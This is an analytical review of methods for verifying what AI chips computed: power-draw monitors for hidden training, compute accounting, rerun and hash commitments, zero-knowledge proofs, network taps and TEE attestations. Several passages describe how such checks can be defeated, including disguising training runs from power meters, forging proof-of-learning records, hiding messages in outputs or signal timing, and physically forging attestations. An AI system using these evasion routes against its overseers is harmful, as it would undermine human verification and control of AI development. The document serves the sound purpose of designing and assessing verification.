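*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests a monitor on workloads that include generating answers. The monitor compares the GPU's supply current with reference recordings of the work the operator has declared and flags anything that looks different, rather than looking specifically for training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model had only 168 million weights, and the operator did not adapt its disguises to the monitor.

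This approach suits a developer willing to declare its work in detail, but it depends heavily on the reference recordings. When Kimpson left one kind of declared work out of them, the fault was obvious because the alarm stayed on for nearly all the time the chip was doing that work. But with one flawed reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms that would have revealed the fault. A rival would therefore want to supervise the recordings, and the developer would have to give it access.

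Putting a probe on every GPU is probably impractical at a site with a hundred thousand of them. Kimpson and colleagues propose using a single meter on the site's power supply to look for the once-a-second pulse. In simulations, this method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large training run. The meter needs only two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. The most effective disguise they tried hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way, and in a small training experiment the disguise increased the computation needed by 93%.

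One meter per site would be among the least intrusive things a developer could offer, but the evidence that it works comes from simulated data. Measurements from real sites are proprietary, and Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference without checking it against real traces. The meter detects a regular rhythm in power draw, so inference in large synchronised batches could also trigger it. Equipment that smooths a site's power draw to protect the electricity grid could weaken the rhythm, in which case the meter would have to sit closer to the chips.

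Ansari wrote in April 2026 that no published study gave a false-positive rate for detecting training from power draw. Several studies now report such rates, but only for single machines or simulated sites.

### Counting the computation

Even a perfect classifier would not show how large a training run was. To determine that, a rival needs compute accounting, which Baker and colleagues describe as estimating the total computation that a group of chips performed and checking that declared jobs account for nearly all of it. If the declared jobs do, those chips could not also have performed a large hidden run.

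Take 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is about the peak speed of an H100, which Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, put at 989 trillion. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose that they reach 40% of their peak. Over 30 days, or about 2.6 million seconds, they perform

1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10⁶ ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP

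If the rival's measurement could be off by 10%, about 10²³ FLOP could be missing from the declarations without the rival noticing. That is a five-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Grok 4. It is still enough to train a respectable small model with 8 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, since training takes roughly 6 FLOP per weight for each token.

For 100,000 chips, the margin would be 10²⁵ FLOP. Ansari explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than this amount has high-impact capabilities.

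An error of only 10% may be optimistic, because utilisation is hard to establish. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1% to around 90%, and that there is no simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation from outside measurements. Pedersen and colleagues, engineers at Nvidia, consider 35–50% healthy for training, but a group of large internal clusters they reviewed averaged about 20%.

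This uncertainty can make an honest developer look dishonest. In the example, the developer used 720,000 chip-hours. If the rival assumed that a competent developer reaches 50% utilisation, it would expect the declared work to take only 576,000. The other 144,000 chip-hours would look like hidden work, even though inefficiency caused them. If the rival allowed for inefficiency, a dishonest developer could use the allowance to hide work.

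Counters inside the chip can narrow the range. Pedersen and colleagues estimated utilisation from the chip's clock speed and the share of time that the GPU's matrix-arithmetic units were busy. In controlled tests, after a correction for how software divides up the arithmetic, the estimate was within 2 percentage points of the true figure. Over 608 real training jobs, the estimates agreed less closely with the utilisation that the training software reported, with a correlation of 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from mistakes in the training software, which in one job reported 54% utilisation when the counters gave about 26%. A rival would have good reason to prefer the counters to a developer's own arithmetic, provided the counters were protected from tampering.

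An outside power meter avoids the tampering problem but is far less precise. Energy use is roughly the number of operations multiplied by the energy per operation, plus a fixed overhead. On an A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured a 25-fold range in energy per operation across different number formats and data, and a twofold range within one common format.

They then calculated how much hidden work a power meter could miss, as a fraction of what the machine could do at full speed in the declared format. They demonstrated a fraction of 0.41 in an experiment and calculated a worst case of 1.16, which exceeds 1 because the chip does some simpler kinds of arithmetic faster than arithmetic in the declared format. If 0.41 applied to the 1,000 chips in the example, they could do about 10²⁴ FLOP of hidden work, as much as the developer declared.

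The fraction falls to 0.059 if the rival also knows the chip's clock speed, can rerun the declared work on its own hardware, and makes favourable assumptions about the hidden work and the chip's overhead. No method of establishing the clock speed is ready for use. Even at 0.059, about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP would be unexplained in the example, somewhat more than with the 10% error.

### Which claims could a log support?

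If the rival can trust the readings and they cover every chip at a site, a log can support the claim that no large training run took place on these chips, but false positives could hide a small one. If the 1,000 chips spent the 30 days serving customers, a false-positive rate of 3.06% would wrongly flag about 22,000 chip-hours as training. At 40% utilisation, that is equivalent to 3 × 10²² FLOP of training. A run that occupied most of the chips for weeks would stand out, unless the developer could disguise it nearly all the time.

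This claim is most useful for a data centre that the developer has reserved for inference. A site that also hosts experiments and training would set off the alarm every day, so the rival would learn little from it. Compute accounting is more informative for such a site.

The claim may also become harder to interpret because, as Ansari warns, the line between training and inference may blur. In reinforcement learning, a common later stage of training, the model generates many answers and the developer adjusts its weights to favour those that scored well. Generating the answers is inference and can take up much of the computing. Rahman and Tajdari do not list reinforcement learning among their ordinary training runs, so their accuracy figures may not apply to it.

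Logs of this kind cannot show that a training run was harmless. A run that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests could use the same chips for the same time, and draw the same power, as a run that removes those refusals. To tell them apart, a rival would need evidence about the data, the code or the finished model.

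## Can a training run be checked without trusting the chips it ran on?

If the developer records what its chips did, a verifier can also check a training run by rerunning part of it on other machines and seeing whether the results match. This is called recomputation. It doesn't need a key built into the original chips or depend on their counters being accurate. It also uses the actual code, data and weights, which telemetry leaves out.

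Two practical problems have limited the use of reruns to check training. GPUs do not always produce the same result when they repeat a computation, and a rerun exposes the developer's secrets to whoever performs it. A rival would also worry that the developer might keep perfect records of one run while using its chips for something else.

### Commit first, rerun later

In the commit-and-challenge method, the developer has to fix its records before it knows which of them anyone will check:

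1. The developer divides the run into segments of, say, 100 training steps and saves the weights at every boundary.
2. It hashes each set of saved weights, along with the code, settings and data for each segment, and publishes the hashes.
3. The verifier picks some segments at random.
4. The developer opens its records for those segments, and someone reruns each one from its starting weights.
5. The verifier checks that the weights at the end of the rerun have the hash that the developer published.

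The hashes also link the segments, since the weights at the end of one are the weights at the start of the next.

Suppose a fraction *f* of the segments is false, the verifier checks *n* of them, and a rerun always exposes a false one. The chance of catching at least one is

P = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya (2026) calculates that 300 samples give the verifier about a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 1% of its segments. If the developer falsified only 0.1%, the chance falls to about 26%, and the verifier needs about 3,000 samples to bring it back to 95%.

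The formula does not include the length of the run, so 300 samples give the same assurance about a large run as about a small one. The computing needed to rerun them depends on how finely the developer divides the run. If a run the size of Grok 4's had 10,000 segments, rerunning 300 of them would take 3% of the original computing, or about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With a million segments, it would take 0.03%.

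But more segments require more saved snapshots of the weights. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) gives the size of one snapshot of a model with 405 billion weights as about 810 GB. At that size, 10,000 snapshots would fill about 8 petabytes, and a million about 800. The developer can keep fewer snapshots and recompute the steps between them on request, but this makes each check slower.

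Random sampling is good at catching wholesale fabrication but can easily miss a small falsehood in an important place, because the formula considers only the number of false segments and not how much each one matters. If one segment in 10,000 were false, 300 checks would miss it about 97% of the time. In a run like Grok 4's, even 0.1% of the compute is 5 × 10²³ FLOP, enough to train a model with 8 billion weights on about 10 trillion tokens.

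Cankaya thinks a modest chance of detection may be enough to deter an opponent that wants to stay hidden, because cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the resulting harm to the cheater, exceeds the expected gain. This seems even more true of a developer that publishes evidence to win trust, since one exposed falsehood would destroy whatever trust the evidence had built.

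### Getting the same answer twice

For the hashes to match, the rerun must reproduce every bit of the original weights. Computers store decimal numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation, so the order of operations can change the result. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million and subtracting 100 million gives 0, because rounding removes the 1, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. A GPU splits each long sum among thousands of parallel threads, and different GPU models split it differently. These tiny discrepancies feed into every later training step.

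Jia and colleagues introduced proof-of-learning in 2021, with a tolerance for these discrepancies. The trainer saved its weights at intervals, and a verifier reran parts of the training and accepted weights that differed slightly from the saved ones. Other researchers then showed that a trainer could forge such proofs, because the tolerance for rounding errors also let false records pass.

In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) aim to remove the allowance altogether. Their trainer does each calculation in 64-bit precision and rounds the result to 32 bits, which removes most discrepancies between GPUs. When a value lies so close to a rounding boundary that another GPU might round it the other way, the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor copies that choice.

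This method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for training an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2 (117 million weights by the paper's count). Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log for GPT-2 grew by about 20 MB at every step.

In Srivastava and colleagues' scheme, an auditor repeats the whole training run instead of a sample. If the final hashes differ, the two sides search through a Merkle tree of saved weights, halving the disputed stretch at each step, until they find where the runs first diverge. A judge then reruns only that stretch. This works well for settling disputes, but the auditor needs the developer's data and weights and enough computing power to train the model again. Srivastava and colleagues left training on many connected GPUs to future work.

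Reproducible training has since become practical for larger models. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report bit-exact training of a Llama model with 7 billion weights on eight H100s, which slowed training by 1.6–8.2%. They fix the choice of software routines that would otherwise vary the order of operations. DeepSeek and Thinking Machines reportedly use deterministic software in production training, and Thinking Machines puts the slowdown at 5%. These settings make results repeatable on one type of GPU, but another type may produce different results.

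Tensor parallelism, the common practice of splitting individual layers of a model across the GPUs in a machine, is still a problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making the communication between these GPUs deterministic reduces its bandwidth by 64–89%. They have designed software that might avoid this loss but have not deployed it.

Checking inference is further along than checking training. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), Cankaya reports that standard inference software already gives repeatable results without slower settings, as long as the operator records the chip model, the exact weights, how the chips share the work, the software versions, and how many requests the chips process together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and it is a single number. With this record, a verifier can imitate the original order of operations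 on different hardware. Cankaya has demonstrated this for a model with 4 billion weights, using software that still needs a lot of optimisation.

Exact matching matters because a verifier that must accept near misses gives the operator room to cheat. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* mentions hidden messages in a model's outputs and unreported extra work in a batch of requests, which an operator could pass off as rounding noise. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, another 2026 proposal, accepts an imperfect match and measures what the match leaves unexplained. The better a permitted computation predicts each output, the less room the operator has to smuggle out the results of undeclared work.

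### Rerunning the work without revealing it

A rival that reran the samples on its own computers would need the developer's code, data and weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers doing the reruns in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak this material, and calls that "a tall order".

A TEE could replace such a data centre. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model that they cannot inspect. The company trains on ordinary chips. AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of layers, records the values that pass between blocks, and gives the customer hashes of those values. If the customer later challenges a block, the system checks that the stored records match the hashes, reruns the block inside a TEE, and compares the output with the records.

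Because the TEE does only the checking, the training cluster does not need confidential computing across thousands of GPUs, which current hardware cannot provide. This method therefore relies less on trusted chips, but the rival still has to trust the TEE's manufacturer.

### Taps, stored records and a sealed room

Cankaya doubts that rival states could ever agree on a digital chip that they both trust, and so tries to do without one. Cankaya assumes that the states have an agreement, and invites other specialists to point out mistakes in the draft.

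The system starts with network taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world. Each tap hashes all the traffic and sends the rival only the hashes, while the developer stores the traffic itself. The developer also writes a manifest of what it claims each stretch of traffic was, such as a customer's request and the model's answer.

The developer must be sure that the rival's taps send out only hashes. A splitter made of fused glass fibres, simple enough for both sides to inspect under a microscope, copies the tap's output to the developer. The developer computes the same hashes from its own records and compares them. It then passes the signal on through its own equipment to remove any message hidden in the signal's timing or light. Another splitter lets the rival confirm that the hashes came through unchanged.

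As long as the developer keeps its records, the rival can challenge any hash, even long afterwards. The developer must then load the matching data into a sealed evaluation environment inside its own data centre. The environment might occupy as few as three server racks. It contains at least three sets of computers, including one that the developer trusts, one that the rival trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each set checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and screens it for violations, such as the use of a forbidden model. If all the sets agree, the system releases a short verdict to both sides. If they disagree, it releases nothing and an investigation begins.

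Ordinary, untrusted GPUs can do the heavy computing in the sealed environment. A small trusted device gives them the inputs but not the answer the developer claimed, so a compromised GPU cannot copy it.

A missing record, or one that doesn't match its hash, counts as a failed challenge. A rerun that gives a different answer is harder to interpret, because a hardware fault or an error in the recorded settings could also explain it.

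The system depends heavily on physical security. Guards, cameras or sensors would monitor who enters the data centre, which devices they touch and whether anyone has changed the taps' wiring. They would also watch for radio or sound signals that could carry data past the taps. Inspectors would examine a random selection of splitters and sensors. Cankaya wants the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

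The design suits inference better than training. A few hundred chips can run a model by themselves, so the tapped cables need to carry little besides requests, answers and files. Chips that train a large model constantly exchange intermediate results. Cankaya sees two options for handling this traffic. The tapped perimeter could surround the entire cluster, or the taps could sample the very fast links inside it. With the first option, the rival would see data go in and a finished model come out, and would rely on the developer's records for everything in between.

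Baker and colleagues face the same trade-off in their sketch of a tapping protocol. They expect that tapping the connections between individual chips would be very difficult, and that taps at the level of servers or racks would be easier to install but might show less of what the rival needs to see.

Nobody has yet built the complete system, although the engineering company Amodo Design is testing some of the parts. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version of the tapping device it proposes in a few months.

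### Showing that every computation is too small to be training

A rival may not need to know what a computation was for if it can establish that the computation was too small to be part of a large training run. Reuter and colleagues (2026) build on this idea in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They call a workload compartmentalised if it breaks down into separate computations, each with limited input, output and arithmetic. They argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot.

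A server needs about 2 MB of input to answer a request of a million tokens, along with a model that the developer committed to beforehand. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much input. Even if the developer cut the run into steps that each used no more text than an ordinary request, each step would also need the latest weights and the other values that the training algorithm carries forward. For one of the largest open models, these come to roughly 10–20 TB, at least five million times the 2 MB.

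Reuter and colleagues argue that a data centre could not pass their checks while carrying out a frontier training run, even with training algorithms designed to evade detection. The developer would not have to reveal confidential information, because the checks depend on the size of each computation and whether it reproduces the recorded output, not on what the model or the request contained.

This can support the claim that a site does only inference, but it doesn't help with a site where the developer openly trains models. A site that passed could still generate answers for reinforcement learning while chips elsewhere updated the weights. The rival would also have to know that it had a record of all the site's traffic, which probably means installing taps.

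### Proving a training step in zero knowledge

A zero-knowledge proof could replace the sealed evaluation environment. The developer's computer turns a claim, such as "this computation on these inputs gave these outputs", into a very large set of equations, then produces a short proof that the developer has values that satisfy them all. Anyone can check the proof without learning the values, so the weights and data can remain secret.

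Researchers have built such systems for inference and for single steps of training. Cankaya reports that one system, zkLLM, took about 13 minutes on one A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion weights. Another, VeriLoRA, proves one step of a light form of fine-tuning on a model of the same size in about four minutes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues object that all these systems first convert the model to a simpler kind of arithmetic, so the proofs cover a close approximation of what the GPU computed. That may be acceptable for inference, but it does not establish that a particular training run took place.

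Their own blueprint is meant to prove the arithmetic that the GPU actually performed. Before training, the developer publishes one hash that covers the training procedure, the data set and the starting weights *W*₀:

*h* = *H*(*H*(procedure) ‖ *R*(data) ‖ *R*(*W*₀))

Here *R* is the hash at the top of a Merkle tree. The auditor then picks random records. The developer runs one training step on them and proves that it followed the committed procedure.

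During the run, the GPUs hash six sets of intermediate values in every layer at every step. If the auditor challenges a step, the developer reruns it on its own GPUs and feeds the values into a proving program, which checks them against the hashes and tests a random sample of the arithmetic. By the same sampling formula, testing 4,605 entries leaves a chance of about 10⁻²⁰ of missing an error that affects 1% of entries.

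The developer can also commit in advance to a limit, such as a maximum number of FLOP. Each proof adds the latest step to a running total and is valid only if the total is still within the limit. This would suit a developer acting alone, which could announce the limit before a run and later prove that it had stayed within it, though the limit would not cover any other run.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues project that a deployable proof of concept could be ready within about 36 months of June 2026, or by about mid-2029. They expect it to slow training by a single-digit percentage, with 1.6–8.2% from making the run deterministic and 0.5–1.5% from hashing. They estimate the total cost at $2–10 million for a run with a $100 million budget. Tensor parallelism would raise the cost until someone solves the bandwidth problem.

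A small experiment from 2026 seems to be evidence against this. Proving that a tiny model had produced one output token took over a million times as long as the model's original forward pass. That proof covered the chip's exact floating-point arithmetic. Proving a version converted to whole numbers was about ten times faster, but its outputs did not exactly match the originals.

The blueprint's percentage is how much the training run slows down, while the million-fold figure is how much more computing it takes to prove a computation afterwards than to run it. Both could be true of the same system if the verifier asked for few enough proofs. At that ratio, a developer that set aside 0.1% of its computing for proofs could prove one token in a billion.

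Checking even such a small fraction can be informative, because the assurance depends on the number of samples. Cankaya considers a company with 200,000 GPUs that handles 17 billion requests a day and devotes 100 GPUs to proofs at zkLLM's speed. Those 100 GPUs could check about 11,000 requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the verifier could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's requests broke the rules.

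Only the slow method has a working implementation, and it covers only inference on tiny models. The blueprint for training has not been built. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give figures for some of its components, such as deterministic training, but describe the targets for the full system as "not yet measured".

They list 13 open problems and say the most dangerous to the project is that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of the backward pass for a model with a million weights or more. A fundamental obstacle there, they say, would force them to rethink the protocol. They presumably mean a proof in the GPU's own arithmetic, since systems that use simpler arithmetic have handled larger models. Srivastava and colleagues cite one that took 22 minutes to prove a training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights.

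The blueprint also covers only the first long round of training, for models that use all their weights on every token. It does not yet cover training across several data centres, reinforcement learning, or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that the last two are increasingly important at the frontier. With so much left to solve, 36 months looks optimistic for a system that could verify a leading developer's whole training process.

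### How much can a developer do alone?

| Method | Steps the developer can take alone | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Commit and rerun | Make the run repeatable, save the weights and publish the hashes | A verifier to choose the samples, and a place to rerun them that the rival trusts |
| Reruns in a TEE | The same, plus rerunning the challenged blocks | Challenges, which a verifier can send from a distance |
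| Cankaya's system | Store the traffic, write the manifest and log the settings for reruns | The rival's taps and computers, a third party's computers, and guards and inspectors on site |
| Proofs of compartmentalisation | Commit to the model and code, and show that small inputs reproduce the outputs | A record of all traffic that the rival trusts, probably from taps |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | Publish the commitments, hash the intermediate values and produce the proofs | Random challenges from a distance, and an auditor's tap on the links between machines |

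A developer can take the steps in the middle column before any rival shows interest. Starting early helps because hashes published during a run are much more convincing than hashes produced after a dispute has begun. The steps would slow training by a few per cent and require extra storage. Cankaya's plan to challenge old records at any later date would work only for runs whose developers had kept such records.

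Publishing hashes alone does not prove that the records describe what the chips did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a developer who produces all the commitments itself could fabricate a consistent set for a computation that never took place as described. They want an independent record of the traffic between machines, preferably from a tap that the auditor owns. Their weaker alternative is a network card that hashes the traffic and signs the result with its own key. A developer could install such cards in an existing cluster without anyone's help, but the rival would have to trust the card and its manufacturer.

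## Why might a rival disbelieve evidence that passes every check?

In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier (2025) describes confidential computing as dividing roles so that one company runs the chip, another secures it, and the customer controls the data.

When a developer offers attestations to a rival, the suspect is the operator of the hardware or the operator's paying customer. If the developer owns the site, it can choose the technicians and work on the hardware for months with nobody else present. A developer hiding a dangerous training run could gain a great deal from tampering, whereas a cloud company has little to gain from tampering with its customers' machines and would lose business if they found out.

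A false report can carry a valid signature, the right random number and matching hashes if someone has tampered with the hardware or the chip's maker is dishonest. The rival can't rule out either possibility by checking the report itself.

### Physical access

In October 2025, Jalen Chuang, Alex Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment can obtain valid-looking attestations, including for Nvidia's GPUs. According to *πCreds* (2026), a proposal for online credentials that itself relies on TEEs, a successful attack of this sort "completely invalidates attestation guarantees".

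Neither Intel nor AMD treated the result as a flaw to fix. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that such physical attacks are outside the company's threat model, the set of attacks a maker intends its product to withstand. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no mitigations.

Goodin (2025), in *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, obtained fuller statements from all three companies:

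- Intel's spokesman said that complete protection against physical attacks on memory would add significantly to the cost of owning the machines. The company is still looking for a better balance.
- AMD pointed to the other layers of security in a modern data centre.
- Nvidia said that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's TDX, reduce the risk to its GPUs. It promised more details once the research was out.

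These answers are reasonable for a bank that rents servers from a large cloud company, because the cloud company has guards and locked rooms. They do not help a rival, since the developer it suspects may employ the guards and hold the keys.

The chipmakers have also been unclear about excluding physical attacks. Goodin found Nvidia claiming that its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers". Schneier argues that physical access is the threat TEEs are supposed to address. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, supports the chipmakers' account that TEEs are designed to defend against hostile software and that recent versions trade physical resistance for speed. Both views can be true, since some customers bought TEEs for protection against a threat they weren't designed to stop.

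A hardware fix does not seem close. Intel's early TEEs for personal computers had stronger protection, but Goodin notes that they covered at most 256 MB of memory, whereas a server may need to protect terabytes. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, says Intel dropped the consumer version partly because of its performance, and considers it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for robust hardware fixes. Blackwell encrypts the links between GPUs, which closes a different gap: Hopper's links are unencrypted. A reply in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, confirms that a physical attack could expose the data on those links, though the equipment may be hard to get.

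The same doubt applies to other evidence that depends on a signature from inside the developer's building. Signed activity logs need accurate counters and an attested monitoring program, and a network card that signs hashes of traffic is also in the developer's possession. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that when the adversary is a state that controls the data centre, attestations from inside it are probably not enough on their own. It rates measurements taken from outside the chips as more robust against some kinds of manipulation.

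Signed evidence can also become invalid later. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) describes a system that checks secret code inside a TEE and signs the verdict together with the code's hash. If someone finds a flaw in the TEE, its maker can revoke the affected version. Certificates from that version then fail verification, and their owner has to repeat the computation on a repaired machine. Repeating it is a minor inconvenience for Imamura's prototype, which scans Python scripts for security problems.

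If a rival distrusted the signature on a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, a developer with only that signature would have no other evidence to offer. If the developer had also published hashes and saved its weights during training, a verifier could still have parts of the run repeated on other machines.

### Who has the machine?

Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that a user cannot tell whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". Several schemes are meant to solve this problem by having an organisation vouch for a particular machine. Sakurai compares the main ones.

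| Scheme | Who vouches | How |
|---|---|---|
| AMD's Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key | A cloud company registered with AMD | The machine signs its reports with a key that AMD ties to that company |
| Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements | The machine's owner | The owner signs a statement that names the machine |
| Proof of Cloud | An alliance of independent organisations | Members may visit the machine, then vote on adding it to a shared registry |
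| TEE Anchor, Sakurai's own proposal | Any organisation | The organisation signs a certificate for the chip's unique number |

Intel's scheme is still new. Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney drafted a standard format for it in July 2026 (*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*). Intel has also released a first version of a tool for preparing the statements, according to a post by Benny_Intel on the company's forum (*Platform Ownership Endorsements*). The extra check need not take long, as TEE Anchor added about five milliseconds to verification in Sakurai's tests.

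All these schemes help a customer check that a server belongs to, say, Google, but they are much less useful to a rival. If the developer owns the machine, an ownership statement only confirms that the party under suspicion has it. Sakurai's analysis excludes attackers who can reach the endorsing organisation's own machines, and makes that organisation responsible for guarding them. Proof of Cloud comes closest to what a rival needs, because its members do not have to trust one another. But a visit only shows where a machine was that day, and the rival still would not know whether anyone had opened it since.

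The evidence is somewhat more credible when the developer rents its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, because the cloud company can vouch for the hardware and keep the developer's staff away from it. A competing company might accept that. A rival state has less reason to, because a government could order a cloud company to attack machines in the company's own data centres, a possibility Goodin raises. The cloud companies also have financial interests in these developers, since Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

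Imamura would avoid the conflict of interest by placing the machine with a neutral third party. He thinks cloud companies are natural candidates, partly because they control access tightly and often do not disclose where their data centres are. This secrecy protects against thieves, but it would probably make a rival state more suspicious, since nobody it trusts could inspect the site.

A neutral host would also need far more hardware for training than for auditing software. Imamura discusses where to run the programs that build and audit software, which need little hardware. A neutral host could also run a safety test of a finished model, but to train a model like Grok 4 over 100 days, it would need something like 100,000 GPUs.

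### The chipmaker and its government

Evidence from a machine is only as trustworthy as the machine's maker, even if nobody has tampered with it. A dishonest maker could certify a chip that does not behave as described, and a government with power over an honest maker could force it to do the same. The evidence would still pass every check, because the checks rely on the maker's own certificates.

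Google trains models on AI chips it designs. If it offered attestations from those chips, a rival would have to trust keys certified by Google, the company under suspicion.

Outsiders can examine only part of Nvidia's system. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) pieces together how it works from scattered documents and experiments on the only component with public source code, and offers informed guesses about what the experiments could not reach. The researchers reported the weaknesses they found to Nvidia. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), at IBM and Ohio State University, returned to the subject in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, which notes that Nvidia layered the new protections over older components to keep existing software working. The resulting complexity gives attackers more places to try and makes the system's guarantees harder to reason about.

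None of this is evidence that Nvidia is dishonest. It does mean that a rival cannot settle the matter by examining the product.

Such suspicion arose between states in 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors (hidden ways into a device) in the H20, a chip designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, and American specialists' remarks that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely. Its notice gave no technical evidence.

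Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. In August its chief security officer, David Reber, repeated the denial in a post called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.*

The denial may well be true, but the Chinese government had no good way to confirm it. Nvidia has stayed at the centre of suspicions between the two countries. In October 2026, China rejected a report of a spy plot against its chief executive (Euronews, *China rejects report of spy plot targeting Nvidia's Jensen Huang*, 2026).

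The Chinese regulator feared what a foreign chip might do to its owner. A government reading an American developer's attestations would instead fear that Nvidia or the American government was helping the developer lie. The H20 dispute is only indirect evidence about this second fear, but a government that suspects a company of hiding a remote switch in its products is unlikely to accept that company's signature as proof of what an American laboratory did.

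The same problem arises with Chinese chips. If a Chinese developer offered reports signed by Huawei hardware, the American government would have to trust Huawei and the Chinese state to believe them. It already distrusts Huawei's communications equipment, and in November 2022 the US Federal Communications Commission barred new authorisations for such equipment on national security grounds.

If a Chinese developer trained on Nvidia chips, its American rival would have fewer doubts about the chips' maker. But the developer would still have physical access to the chips, and it would face the risk that worried the Chinese regulator. An American developer could give China the same assurance about the maker only by training on Chinese chips.

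### Should rivals stop looking for a chip they can both trust?

Cankaya, whose system of network taps and sealed computers avoids relying on such a chip, thinks researchers should put much less effort into creating one. Cankaya's first reason is that it is hard to prove a chip contains nothing hidden. Researchers have made malicious changes to a chip by altering only the traces of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. The changes added no circuits and left the layout the same, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal them.

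A trustworthy processor would not be enough either, because it depends on other components. A device that intercepts traffic on an optical cable, for example, needs a sophisticated signal processor just to turn light into bits. Cankaya notes that securing the supply of such parts to even one government's satisfaction takes years and expensive facilities.

Cankaya cites a precedent from nuclear arms control. An inspector may want to confirm that an object is a warhead without learning its design. The inspector needs a device that gives an accurate answer, and the host needs that device to reveal nothing else. By Cankaya's account, researchers have worked for three decades on electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One review of that work found no accepted way to prove that an electronic system has no vulnerabilities.

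This precedent is strong evidence against a quick solution. An AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and runs a lot of software, so it should be much harder to vet than a device that makes one kind of measurement. But the precedent doesn't rule out a shared chip, and most of the researchers who want to keep working on one don't promise it soon.

Baker and colleagues propose openly publishing and heavily vetting the designs for the parts of a chip that handle secure start-up, confidential computing and resistance to tampering. Chipmakers would have to adopt these designs in their leading products. A verifier would scan samples of the finished chips and compare their layout with the published design. At the AViD workshop, Quintus Kilbourn of the research company Flashbots discussed open hardware that outsiders could inspect more easily. Adam Chlipala of MIT argued there that cheaper mathematical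 proofs of correctness could remove many hardware and software flaws.

An open design would let a rival check the plans for flaws and deliberate backdoors. It would not fully answer Cankaya's objection, because a scan of the layout could miss a change that doesn't alter it. The rival would still have to trust or supervise the factory.

The disagreement is largely about timing. Cankaya wants a system that engineers could add to existing data centres within weeks or months, whereas new AI chips take years to develop. Baker and colleagues consider what states could eventually build. They expect built-in features to leave the smallest margin of error in the long run, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe problems with relying on these features today. For a developer deciding what to offer in the next year or two, Cankaya's argument is stronger.

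### Sealing the hardware and adding other witnesses

Even if nobody can prove that a chip is sound, a verifier can still try to keep anyone from tampering with it after installation. *AViD Workshop 2026* recommends enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute, a speaker at the workshop, presented ways to detect tampering from the hardware's physical properties.

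Cankaya considers seals and similar devices a useful extra layer but doubts that they will withstand a highly capable state soon, if ever. The design therefore relies heavily on physical monitoring, perhaps by guards of varied backgrounds who would watch one another as well as the machines. Baker and colleagues nevertheless list tamper-proof server enclosures among the things engineers have to design and manufacture.

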